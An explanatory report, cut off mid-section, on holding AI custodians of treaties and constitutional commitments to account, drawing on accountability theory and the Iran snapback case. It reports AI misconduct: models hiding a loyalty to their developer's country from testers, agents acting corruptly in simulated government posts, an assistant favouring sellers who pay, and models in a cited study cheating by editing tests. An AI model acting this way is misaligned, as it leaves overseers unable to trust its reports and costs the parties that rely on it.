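# Whether an AI custodian of collective commitments can be held accountable

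## What is a custodian of a collective commitment, and why give the job to an AI?

A collective commitment is a promise by which a society or a group of states limits its own later choices, such as a constitutional rule against jailing journalists or a treaty that caps two countries' warheads. Those who made the promise and must live under it (the parties) often appoint an outsider (the custodian) to hold them to it. Courts serve as custodians of constitutions, and inspectorates and arbitral panels serve as custodians of treaties.

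A government can influence human custodians by bribing a judge, threatening an inspector or filling a panel with its friends. Partly for this reason, several authors have proposed giving some of the work to an AI, which has no family to threaten and no use for money. Their proposals raise an old question about anyone who holds power on behalf of others: whom does the custodian answer to, and what happens when it does the job badly? An official can explain herself to a parliament, and she can lose her salary or her post. The equivalents for a machine are much less clear. People who would have bribed the official might also try to influence the company that built the AI.

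### Why a promise needs an enforcer

Groups bind themselves because they can foresee that they will later want to do something else. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best when people make it is no longer best when they have to carry it out. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose that society does best if nobody builds houses there, but that once houses are built, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will never pay. Prospective residents do not believe it, because they can see that the government will prefer to protect their houses once they have moved in. They build, and the army's engineers then construct the levees. A law against building on the plain would have stopped them.

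The problem arises even when the government wants what its citizens want and nothing unexpected happens, according to *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the pair's Nobel prize. In the two-period version of the model, the best plan takes into account how people's expectations about second-period policy change what they do in the first period. A government that chooses afresh in the second period ignores this effect, because the first period is over and can't be changed. The original plan and the later choice coincide only if expectations don't influence first-period behaviour, or if that behaviour doesn't affect welfare.

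The usual remedy is to take the later decision away from the later government. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences traces the central bank reforms that many countries made from the early 1990s to this line of research. The economist David Henderson similarly reads the United States Constitution as a set of promises with an independent judiciary to enforce them.

States have a harder time making credible commitments because no court or police force stands above them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, define a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe a state will uphold. They give two reasons for disbelief that apply to any long promise, which are shifts in power and shifts in intentions. A penalty that hurts a state today may look trivial once that state has grown much stronger, and governments and the people in them change. A custodian is supposed to help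 with both, but it also raises the problem of how to bind the custodian itself. *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment devices for software agents, notes from auction theory that many standard auction designs stop working once the auctioneer can exploit what he learns from the bids, unless something commits the auctioneer too.

### The four jobs of a custodian

"Custodian" covers four jobs, and one body may hold several of them.

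Watching for breaches means collecting facts by counting warheads, reading meters and visiting laboratories. Some commitments have no watcher. The international ban on biological weapons has 189 member countries but still no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) reported in November in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The promise and the watcher can also be created by separate treaties. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a model agreement on AI development from the website If Anyone Builds It, notes that one treaty set up the International Atomic Energy Agency and another contains the promise not to spread nuclear weapons.

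Judging means deciding whether the facts amount to a breach. This requires interpretation, because parties rarely break a rule in exactly the way its drafters imagined. In practice, most of the argument is about this step.

Carrying out the penalty can mean seizing a deposit, withdrawing a trade concession or, at the extreme, using force. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining among future AI systems, suggests that parties would more easily agree on an overseer that only verifies commitments than on one that also punishes those who break them, and that the verifier would still bring many of the benefits.

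Refusing to carry out forbidden orders differs from a custodian's other jobs because the refuser works for one of the parties and so is not an outsider in the ordinary sense. A soldier who refuses to fire on a crowd does this job, as does a clerk who refuses to sign an unlawful warrant. An AI that refuses its own government's orders still counts as a custodian if the other parties to the treaty had a say in what it must refuse, and this report includes it on that basis.

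### What the AI consists of

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training process, rather than a person, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against examples and tests. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and can retrain it to behave differently. The operator is the organisation that runs the model, supplies the data it works on, and writes its standing instructions. These instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, set out the model's role, and the model receives them before every exchange. One company may be both developer and operator.

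An AI agent is a model with the means to act. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) describes agents as systems that take instructions in ordinary language and then pursue difficult goals on their own, using tools such as web search. The AI custodian that the parties agree on is therefore a combination of weights, instructions and incoming data. The same weights may produce a different verdict if the instructions change or the data is false.

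### Treaty-following AI

Maas and Olasunkanmi put forward the most fully developed proposal in December 2025. Under it, a treaty-following agent generally obeys the state that deploys it but refuses any goal or action that would breach a designated treaty. These agents would mostly do non-legal work, such as logistics, intelligence analysis, economic planning and military work.

Proponents want treaty-following agents because they worry that an agent loyal to its government but indifferent to law might break a treaty whenever a breach looked useful, without being ordered to. Other states could not tell such breaches from ones the government had ordered and would tend to assume the worst, so even an honest government would struggle to prove its good faith. Human staff provide some restraint, because some dislike breaking the rules, some leak to the press, and some fear prosecution or a foreign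 travel ban. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that lawless agents would remove most of that restraint, and that treaty-following ones would restore it by design. They also hope for less intrusive inspections, because the fear of exposing secrets to inspectors has hampered arms control before.

In the simplest version, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it acts. It checks whether its goal, or any step towards it, might conflict with the treaty. In doubtful cases, it identifies the relevant provision and considers the plausible readings. If the text does not make clear which is right, it consults other rules of international law or the rulings of an arbitral body attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings. It then estimates how likely the action is to count as a breach. If that risk exceeds the level the parties accepted in advance, the agent refuses and may suggest another route.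 A full legal analysis of every small decision would take too much computing time, so the agent might rely on rules of thumb for routine matters or consult stored reasoning from similar cases.

In one experiment that Maas and Olasunkanmi cite, researchers anonymously entered AI-written briefs in the 2025 Jessup competition, a prestigious student contest in international law. The briefs earned average to superior marks, in some cases nearly perfect ones, though the judges found the substantive analysis weaker than the organisation and prose. Those were 2025 models, and legal skill is probably not where the proposal will fail. It is more vulnerable on two other points. First, each state must be able to check that the other's agents really run with the treaty in their instructions, and still do after the inspectors leave. Second, the scheme assumes that a model can reflect on a legal question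 and act on the answer, which *Mind The Gap* (2026), a paper on agents and legal frameworks, singles out as a technical gap.

### An arbiter and enforcer for deals between powers

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a much larger role for AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The essay is about bargains that make sense only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units or with 1. If both value every tenfold increase equally, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the total would give each 5,000.

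The flood plain problem is more dangerous here. Once one power is confident of winning everything, it does better by breaking the deal, and neither sanctions nor a ruined reputation will stop it. Forethought considers several devices that might. Each state could hand some decisions to an AI system built to retaliate in proportion to any breach, even when retaliation no longer served any purpose. Each could install a system able to damage its own state if that state defected. Or the two could jointly build an impartial military, controlled by AI systems bound to the terms of the deal.

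The joint military would enforce penalties on a scale that no human custodian ever has. The essay itself raises an objection from history, that an enforcer strong enough to be credible is the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought replies that the motives of a jointly designed AI could "in principle" be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Other writers go further and argue that AI-run institutions could stay loyal to their founding purpose for very long periods. Forethought's reply depends heavily on whether such motives can be secured and verified in practice. The essay concedes that one state might find it hard to confirm what the other's self-commitment system was doing, and that leaders might find all these mechanisms too strange or untested to rely on. Its author is unsure whether a deal of this size could be enforced, but is more hopeful than not.

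For bargains between private people, the essay describes a milder version in which the AI only judges. The two sides choose a model, perhaps one that does not exist yet, from a developer they both roughly trust. They agree on the wording of a question, when to ask it, and the fairness tests the model must pass first. The model then rules for one side or cancels the deal. Forethought sees some structural advantages over a human arbiter: the model has no personal tie to either side, its biases may be easier to audit, and it may already have a record of answering many similar questions fairly.

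### A mediator on sealed hardware

A third group of proposals comes from computer security. Two rivals may want an answer that depends on what both of them know, such as whether their terms for a deal overlap, without showing each other the details. Cryptography can do this for well-defined calculations, but not easily for questions that depend on what a document means. Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argued that a capable language model could in some settings serve as a trusted third party, provided that it keeps no memory of the exchange and that strict controls govern what leaves the system.

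*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a working prototype. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter. The parties can check remotely what is running there. A party sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint and the number together with a secret key held in the hardware. If the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches the program that everyone approved, the party knows that this program is running now and that nobody has replayed an old signature.

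Even a sealed model can reveal secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained the model to resist repeating sensitive text and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that reveals too much. In tests on three kinds of task, including answering questions about a private document and searching a private database, the system was nearly as accurate as the ordinary model and leaked very little. Performance on unrelated tasks fell by less than six percentage points. Purely cryptographic methods for running such models, by comparison, can take hundreds of seconds for each word fragment.

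Parties to a treaty could use this tool to monitor and judge compliance on evidence that neither side wants to publish, but it could not punish anyone. They must also trust the maker of the chip, and Duddu and He exclude from their threat model attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. A more basic limit is that the signature establishes only which program is running, and the program that both sides approved can still judge badly.

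### What exists today

No state has yet handed a treaty to an AI custodian. The nearest thing to an official plan came in September 2025, when President Trump told the United Nations that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons ban by "pioneering an AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel 2025, Carnegie Endowment). *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, an analysis in the student-run journal Georgetown Security Studies Review, argues that such a system could help members collect and compare the information they already share, but cannot create an inspection regime to which they have never agreed. Albania has gone further in domestic politics, at least in name, by appointing an AI system as a minister.

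Treaty-following AI is still only an idea, and so is law-following AI, the broader proposal to apply the same principle to law in general. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, still introduce the broader proposal as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI. The components are more developed. Capable agents are in wide use, the large cloud companies rent out sealed hardware that can run language models, and Scale AI has marketed a military model as trained on material that includes the laws of war. Researchers have also begun to study how AI agents behave when they can negotiate binding contracts, as in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), but these experiments involve promises among software agents in a test environment, which are very different from promises between governments.

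### A running example

Suppose two rival states promise each other to cap the total computation used to train any single AI model. Each places $10 billion in escrow, where a neutral third party holds the money until the terms of the agreement release it. An AI reads the meters at both states' data centres and decides whether either state has broken the cap. If it finds a breach, it releases the offender's deposit to the other state. The AI works for neither government, so it has no orders from them to refuse. A developer trained it, and an operator runs it, writes its standing instructions and connects it to the meters.

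The deposit has weaknesses unrelated to AI. Patell and Guest, who examine escrow as a way for the United States to reassure its rivals, name three. If the money is returned on a fixed date, a state can comply until then and cheat the day after. The right sum is hard to find, because a deposit large enough to deter cheating may be more than any parliament will approve, and $10 billion could look small beside the gains from breaking a cap on the most valuable technology of the period. A state that grows strong enough may also be able to take its deposit back by force.

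The AI adds a different kind of risk. If it misreads a meter, or accurately reads a meter that gives a false reading, a state that kept its promise loses $10 billion. The two governments have not yet named anyone that state could complain to.

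## What does it mean to hold a custodian to account?

A state that loses $10 billion to a mistaken ruling will want to hear the reasons for it and contest them before someone who can correct the mistake. Political scientists use "accountability" to mean an arrangement that allows this, though many people use the word for good conduct in general. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, an article on the European Union, Bovens (2007) compares the looser concept to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and replaces it with a narrow one that an observer can check for.

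### Bovens's definition

Accountability in the narrow sense is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment. The actor may then face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition. Bovens includes it because this possibility, even if nobody ever imposes any consequences, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanction" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anyone may still get a wrong put right. For him, consequences range from prison to bad publicity and include the forum's power to block or amend the actor's decision. A body other than the forum may impose them, as when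 an audit office exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

Neither transparency nor control is enough to pass this test, though both are often taken for accountability. If the AI in the running example published every meter reading and ruling, that transparency would help a forum but would not create one. Orders, budgets and regulations all control conduct, but they count as accountability only where the actor has to explain itself to somebody. This distinction matters a good deal for machines, because an operator can rewrite an AI's standing instructions in an afternoon, which is more control than most governments have over their judges, without the AI having to justify anything.

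Suppose the two states set up a joint commission to hear complaints. The AI could give the commission a written justification of its ruling and answer any number of follow-up questions, although the commission would need separate tests to find out whether those answers gave the real reasons. The commission could then annul the ruling. This formally meets Bovens's definition, since a reversal is a consequence. But a human arbitrator minds being reversed, and may lose work over it. Nobody has shown that a reversal leaves an AI worse off, and if it doesn't, the reversal gives the AI no reason to take more care next time.

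The commission would also have to work out whom to hold to account. So many people contribute to decisions in large organisations that outsiders struggle to tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can hold the whole organisation liable, blame its head, blame any member, or judge each person on their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last is the fairest, and gives the example of medical tribunals that examine what an individual doctor did. In the running example, a wrong ruling could be caused by the developer, the operator, the technicians who calibrated the meters or the governments that approved the arrangement, or by a combination that none of them foresaw.

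### Seven ways to hold power to account

Voters hold many domestic officials to account, but treaties have no electorate. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) identifies seven mechanisms that operate there instead. The table below applies each to two possible custodians in the running example: a human arbitrator whom the two states appoint jointly, and the AI.

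| Mechanism | Who uses it, and the cost it imposes | Human arbitrator | AI custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Leaders of an organisation; lost career prospects | A presiding arbitrator can give her lesser cases or block her promotion | The model has no career, though the operator's staff do |
| Supervisory | States; narrower powers or loss of office | The two states can narrow her mandate or end her term | The two states can do the same, if the operator cooperates |
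| Fiscal | Funders; a smaller budget | The states can cut her office's funds | The operator loses its fee |
| Legal | Courts; anything from narrower authority to criminal penalties | A court can jail her for taking a bribe | A court can annul a ruling or pursue the companies, but cannot jail a model |
| Market | Investors and customers; lost business or dearer capital | Future parties can hire someone else | The developer may lose customers for all its products |
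| Peer | Similar organisations; lost cooperation | Other jurists can criticise her and stop working with her | Other models can check its rulings, but somebody must act on what they find |
| Public reputation | Peers and the public; lost prestige and self-esteem | She can be shamed | The developer's name suffers |

When the custodian is an AI, the loss usually falls on a company. An AI is supposedly immune to bribery because it has no salary, career or reputation for a briber to exploit. That is an argument for appointing one, but it also means that a forum holding it to account has nothing to take away from it.

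Market accountability may be an exception. A developer sells the same model to many customers, and a scandal over one treaty ruling could cost it far more than the treaty pays. Grant and Keohane find that firms with consumer brands are more vulnerable to market pressure than firms the public doesn't know. They also find that international organisations, despite the complaints about them, are generally more accountable than companies, because member states fund them and supervise them closely. On that evidence, the parties would do better to have an international body operate the AI than to hire a private contractor.

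The mechanisms differ in who may use them. Grant and Keohane distinguish delegation, where those who entrusted the power-holder with its power have the right to judge it, from participation, where the people affected by its decisions have that right. The two can conflict badly. The World Bank, for example, answers to the governments that fund it, while critics want it to answer to the poor people affected by its loans. A cap on AI training would affect laboratories, investors and countries that never signed the treaty. But being affected is too broad a test by itself, because it would give every buyer of petrol the right to hold OPEC, the oil producers' group, to account.

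In practice, then, the forum would probably consist of the two governments, which are also the parties that the AI is there to restrain.

### Agents and trustees

*Two Logics of Delegation* (Majone, 2001) distinguishes two reasons for delegating a decision. The first is efficiency. A minister with too much to do looks for staff who share her views, and she writes their contracts so that she can correct them. The second is credibility. A government that wants outsiders to believe it will keep its word hands the decision to someone it cannot control, because an agent who has to follow the politician's directions, in Majone's words, "could not possibly enhance the commitment". In this case, the best choice is a person whose values visibly differ from the government's own.

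In *Agents or Trustees*, a study of international courts, Alter (2008) calls the second kind of appointee a trustee. States choose trustees for their personal or professional reputation, let them decide by their own best judgment, and expect them to serve a beneficiary other than the states themselves. So although an agent fails by going against the wishes of those who hired it, a judge may be obliged to do so. Grant and Keohane point out that judges have a duty to resist the people who empowered them when those people want them to bend the law.

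A custodian is useful only if it is a trustee, and this puts its credibility in conflict with its accountability. Any power that lets the parties punish a custodian for a bad ruling also lets them punish it for a good ruling they dislike. If they give up that power, they can no longer correct a custodian that is careless or corrupt. This conflict arises with any custodian, but it is starker with an AI because the powers to control it are so strong. A government that controls the operator can have the AI's instructions rewritten before the next ruling, and the rival state would be foolish to trust anything the AI then decided. If neither government can change the instructions, an AI that misreads meters will go on misreading them.

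Human institutions soften the conflict in two main ways. First, they limit what the forum may judge. A trustee can defend an unpopular decision by showing that it was within her powers and served the purpose for which she received them, so the forum asks whether she did her job, not whether it liked the result. This helps only if the forum can be trusted to keep to that question. Second, they divide control over the custodian among several parties. Alter describes how, at international courts, each state nominates its own candidates, no single state controls the bench, and a government that wants to punish a court must first persuade other governments that the court overstepped.

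States that lose a case also try to persuade the judges to accept their own readings of the rules, and if that fails, they tell everyone else that the judges got the law wrong. Judges care about this because they cannot carry out their own rulings and need others to comply. Alter concludes that threats to cut budgets or end appointments have relatively little effect on people with strong professional norms, some of whom would accept a political sanction rather than damage their professional standing. An AI might be just as hard to threaten, but it does not belong to a profession, so it has no professional standing to lose.

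Trustees have less freedom in practice than this account might suggest. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation and found, to his surprise, that legal constraints on the European Commission were generally more closely associated with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. Governments apparently tend to place legal limits on the people they have promised not to instruct. Elsig and Pollack (2012), in *Agents, trustees, and international courts*, tested whether states use appointments to influence judges at the World Trade Organization. The United States later blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the organisation's appeals body had too few members to hear a case.

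Limits of this kind suit an AI custodian fairly well. The parties could fix its powers and instructions in the treaty, require both signatures for any change, and not interfere with individual rulings. Each state could then be confident that nobody had tampered with the AI between rulings, but not that the AI did its job well.

### Choosing a custodian whose motives are already right

Much of the conflict would disappear if the parties could appoint a custodian that hardly needed correcting. Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, calls this the selection model. The more familiar alternative is the sanctions model, in which voters or employers assume that an agent will misbehave unless watched. Mansbridge thinks it often makes more sense to appoint someone who already wants to do the right thing and mostly leave them in the job.

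Mansbridge's argument is partly psychological. In a 1971 experiment by the psychologist Edward Deci, people solved puzzles over three sessions, and some were paid for each puzzle they solved in the second. When the experimenter left the room during the third session, those who had been paid did fewer puzzles than the others. The money had made the task less enjoyable for them. Mansbridge expects heavy supervision to do similar damage to officials who care about their work.

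Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, adds that selection is efficient where agents face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor, and need to act flexibly. These conditions describe a custodian's work fairly well. For example, the drafters of a training cap cannot anticipate every way a laboratory might disguise one large training run as several small ones.

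The selection model is the best theoretical case for an AI custodian. It does not rely mainly on punishment, so the AI's indifference to punishment is only a minor defect. A developer would train an AI to apply the cap faithfully, and the parties would satisfy themselves that the training had succeeded, then intervene only when something went wrong.

Mansbridge attaches two conditions, however. The agent must already want, for reasons of its own, to act much as the principal would like. The principal must also have good information about those reasons, or about a pattern of past conduct that reveals them.

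Training might meet the first condition, but that condition is hard to state for a commitment. Because of time inconsistency, the custodian has to share the aims of the signatories and resist those of their successors, even though both represent the same states.

The second condition raises more problems, although in one respect an AI can be better documented than any judge. Testers can try it on more disputes in a week than a judge hears in a career. They can offer it bribes, threaten it, and run the same case twice with the names of the two states swapped. The record also applies to every exact copy of the model, whereas a judge's successor has to build her own.

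A model's test record shows its conduct, but the parties also need to know about its motives. Imagine two models that give the same answer in a million test cases. One always applies the cap evenly. The other does so except when a ruling would ruin its developer's home country. Unless the tests include such a case, the parties cannot use them to tell the two models apart. A human candidate might hide a similar loyalty, but investigators know from long experience to start with her bank account, family and former employers. For a model, they would have to examine the training history or the weights, and methods for reading motives from weights remain imperfect. The state that hosts the developer may also know much more about the training than its rival does. If the developer retrains the model, part of the test record no longer describes the system in use.

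Even with well-chosen people, Mansbridge wants some monitoring, some sanctions and an easy way to remove a bad choice. She describes the cases that meet her conditions as a "small but significant set". For routine supervision, she borrows a distinction from the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz between police patrols, which constantly look for wrongdoing, and fire alarms, which let the people harmed by it call for help. She prefers alarms for trustworthy officials. In the running example, a state that has just lost its deposit would certainly raise the alarm. But a state that benefits from an error would keep quiet, and if an AI overlooks a breach, there may be nobody who knows there is anything to report.

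The reasons for supervising people lightly are also weaker for machines. Deci's human subjects lost interest in puzzles, but there is no comparable evidence that an AI judges treaties less well when somebody checks its work. Parties who followed Mansbridge's reasoning and admitted how little they knew about the AI's motives would test it very hard before appointing it, then watch it more closely than she would watch a judge.

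### Judges and ropes

The parties might hope to avoid all this by appointing a custodian that exercises no judgment. The usual image is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without drowning himself to reach them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore him if he begged for release. Writers on constitutions have long compared a society's basic laws to those ropes. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron attacked the comparison in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Kis (2009) sets out Waldron's objections to answer them.

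Ulysses has good reason to prefer his earlier decision because he knows he will be out of his mind when he hears the song. One objection to the analogy is that a later majority that reads a basic right differently from the founders may simply disagree with them in good faith, as people in any complex society do. Waldron adds that a rule delaying legislation would deal with passing panics without giving judges the last word.

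The other objection bears more directly on custodians. Ulysses remains in charge of his own fate while his crew hold him because they need only carry out his precise instructions. A constitutional court, by contrast, must decide what abstract principles require in cases the founders never considered. Judges who do this are deciding for the community rather than carrying out a decision it has already made.

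Kis accepts that courts exercise judgment but denies that self-government is therefore lost. He argues that if independent judgment were enough to disqualify judges, it would also disqualify elected legislators, who vote on their own convictions and take no binding instructions from voters. Waldron does not want to disqualify legislators. In Kis's view, self-government depends on whether people keep adequate control over those they give authority to, and precise instructions are only one way to keep it.

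Jon Elster, the social theorist who did most to popularise the Ulysses comparison, later had doubts about it himself. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted that framers of constitutions are often trying to bind other people, such as opponents and successors, rather than themselves, and that a society, unlike Ulysses, has nobody outside it to enforce its commitments. The book's chapter on constitutions opens with a passage in which Spinoza compares Ulysses's crew to judges whom a king has told to disregard any of his commands that break the law. The comparison is revealing because judges and sailors can both change their minds.

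An AI could be built for either role. A simple program that adds up meter readings and compares the total with a fixed number is close to a rope. The parties can inspect it before they sign, and if it fails, they can hold whoever made or maintained it responsible. A language model that decides whether four training runs with shared data count as one run does what Waldron's judges do. Its ruling settles what the treaty means, and the next laboratory will plan around it. The parties could not have approved that ruling by inspecting the model before they signed, because the question had not yet come up. They therefore need the custodian to give reasons, and a forum that understands those reasons well enough to reject bad ones and can correct a reading before it becomes a rule.

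The parties could keep to the simple program by drafting a narrower cap, but a laboratory that can split its runs will then comply with the letter of the treaty while defeating its purpose. Relying more on judgment and less on plain numbers makes a treaty harder to evade, but it also increases the need for a forum to which the custodian must answer.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

*Parchment and Politics*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, asks what could bind powerful people in politics the way ropes bound Ulysses, since they have to choose to obey the rules that constrain them. In its nuclear dealings with Iran, the United Nations came about as close to an automatic constraint as diplomats have managed.

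In 2015, Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in resolution 2231. The negotiators expected that Russia or China might use their vetoes to protect Iran if it cheated, so they designed a procedure in which a veto couldn't stop sanctions from returning. Any of the states in the deal could notify the Council of serious non-compliance. Thirty days later, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

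Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four of the Council's fifteen votes on 19 September, and a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also received four a week later. The sanctions returned at the end of the month, as the mechanism provided.

Russia and China declared that this had no legal effect. They argued that the three European states had no right to trigger the mechanism because those states had not kept their own side of the deal and had skipped its procedure for settling disputes. In October, the two governments joined Iran in telling the United Nations that resolution 2231 had expired. UN sanctions work only when national governments stop ships, freeze accounts and refuse export licences, so enforcement has large gaps when two permanent members of the Security Council regard the sanctions as void.

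The United States had already tried to use the same mechanism in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Most members of the Council held that a state outside the deal could not trigger it, and when Washington announced that the sanctions were back, almost every other government carried on as before. The text of the resolution was the same on both occasions, but fewer governments accepted that the United States had the right to invoke it.

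The $10 billion deposits would be easier to enforce than this in one respect, because a neutral bank would already hold the money and the AI would need only that bank to act, whereas the Security Council needs nearly two hundred governments. But the bank has to accept the AI's ruling as valid, and the losing state may ask a court to freeze the payment or put pressure on the country where the bank operates. Even without disputing the meters, that state could argue, as Russia and China did, that the other side had broken the agreement first and had lost the right to invoke it. For Grant and Keohane, accountability requires general recognition of who may judge whom, and an AI cannot create that recognition by ruling in its own favour.

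## Is an AI harder to corrupt than a human official?

Parties could accept weak ways of holding a custodian to account if the custodian almost never went wrong. The main argument for appointing an AI is that it would need less correcting than a person, because the usual ways of corrupting people would not work on it. The strongest form of this argument concerns machines that nobody has built yet. But researchers have tested how existing models respond to sympathetic litigants, threats, clever talkers and dishonest orders, and the models resist some of these much better than others.

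### The argument for incorruptibility

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that institutions staffed by AI could pursue a fixed goal, such as enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, for millions of years. It also suggests that rival nations could design an AI around a compromise between their interests and give it the power to enforce that compromise. Such an AI would in effect be a custodian of their collective commitments.

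The argument is that people who work for an institution also want things for themselves, such as survival, status and sex, and a briber or blackmailer can exploit those wants. A designer who understood well enough how training produces goals could build an AI that pursued only the intended goal.

That goal must then stay the same over time. Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and their successors think differently, but software does not age and engineers can copy it exactly. If they store several copies of each piece of data, the chance that random damage will alter most of them falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping copies in many places also protects the AI against earthquakes and deliberate attacks.

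If an AI judges badly, an exact copy of it will too, so the institution has to test the AI before relying on it. Testers can put it through many simulated crises, including some designed to bring out bad behaviour. They may also be able to read its intentions from its internal computations, if the tools for this become good enough.

An AI that passes every test might still change as it learns about the world, so the institution can keep resetting it to a state that testers have already examined. For a difficult ruling, the institution can start a fresh copy of the original and tell that copy only what it needs to know about the case. A human judge who has grown close to one side over ten years can't be reset in this way.

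Finally, many copies of the AI can vote. Each receives a slightly different account of the same case and decides separately, and the institution adopts the majority's answer. If each copy errs one time in ten and the errors are independent, a majority of five copies will err less than one time in a hundred.

All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, which means getting an AI to have the goals its designers intended. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that nobody has solved it. They claim only that a solution is feasible with enough time and effort, and they point out that a stable institution needs a fairly easy version, because the AI need not be cleverer than a person and its makers can use slow and expensive methods if they have no competitors. They also acknowledge that tests could miss an AI that behaves badly only in a situation its testers cannot simulate. They propose supervising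 the AI closely whenever such an unusual situation arises, or inspecting its workings.

A treaty custodian would be in a weaker position than the institution they describe, which has uncontested military and economic power. The AI in the running example sits in a data centre on somebody's territory, between two much stronger states. Copying, resets and votes also work best against accidents, whereas a state with $10 billion at stake will look for the weakest point. After a reset, a fresh copy does not remember that one of the parties lied to it last month. Somebody has to write a summary to inform it, which gives that person a good deal of influence over the ruling.

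### What it costs to buy an official

The economists Gary Becker and George Stigler analysed corrupt law enforcers in 1974, and a simple adaptation of their approach shows what changes when the enforcer is a machine. Suppose that somebody offers an official a bribe, B. If she takes it, there is a probability p that the authorities will catch her, in which case she loses a job worth W to her and suffers a penalty S. Taking the bribe also costs her m in conscience, whether or not anybody finds out. If she cares only about the expected gain, she accepts when

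B > p(W + S) + m

Let p be 0.2, W $1,000,000, S $500,000 and m $100,000. Her expected loss from getting caught is a fifth of $1,500,000, or $300,000. Adding the cost to her conscience gives a threshold of $400,000.

Paying enforcers so well that they have a lot to lose may work for customs officers, but not for a custodian holding $10 billion. The deposit is 25,000 times as large as the official's threshold, and raising the threshold to $10 billion by pay alone would require giving her a job worth about $50 billion. Better policing wouldn't help much either, because even if she were certain to get caught, her threshold would be only $1.6 million. With this much money at stake, the parties have to rely on finding people whose consciences would stop them from taking a bribe of any size, and on making the briber corrupt several of them at once.

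For an AI, W and S are zero, so the chance of detection no longer matters. The bribe also has no value to the AI, which has nothing to spend it on. Only m remains, which in an AI is a trained disposition to apply the commitment faithfully.

The briber will therefore turn to the people who can change the AI's weights, instructions or data. These people have their own jobs, fears and consciences, and the briber can choose whom to approach. If any one of twenty engineers can alter the meter readings, the briber needs only the one who would accept the smallest bribe. Requiring two engineers for every change would force the briber to pay both.

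Money is also only one way to corrupt a custodian. A party could threaten it, persuade it or give it false evidence, and anyone with authority over it could give it an order. Having no bank account does not protect an AI from any of these.

### Payment

An AI can behave corruptly without wanting money. Language models learn from human writing, which describes many corrupt officials, and a model in an official's role may imitate them. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) placed AI agents in simulated government posts and scored 28,112 transcript segments for rule-breaking and abuse. Among models whose scores had room to vary, the structure of the government affected corruption more than the choice of model did. Parties who wanted an honest custodian would therefore have to test the model within the arrangement they planned to use, since a good record under other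 rules might not carry over.

A payment can also corrupt an AI's decisions without being offered to the AI. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping assistant whose platform has told it to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. The assistant follows these instructions, and the shopper pays too much. If a seller paid for this treatment, the money would go to the platform. Similarly, a state could buy a ruling from an AI custodian by paying its operator.

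An AI has a real but narrow advantage over a human official. A party that approaches it directly has nothing to offer it, whereas a judge may have debts that a bribe would help pay.

### Threats

A threat works on a person because she has something to lose. An official may refuse a bribe for fear of losing her job, but a blackmailer can use that same fear against her, and can threaten her family too. An AI has no job or family to lose, but a model trained on human writing might still respond to threatening words as a frightened person would.

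Models behave very differently under pressure. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports 600 trials, run in September and October, in which five models attempted coding tasks that they could not complete honestly because one of the tests contradicted the instructions. A model could report the contradiction, or cheat by editing the test or writing code to satisfy it. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86 per cent of its trials, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in their 240 combined trials, and reported the bad test in 238.

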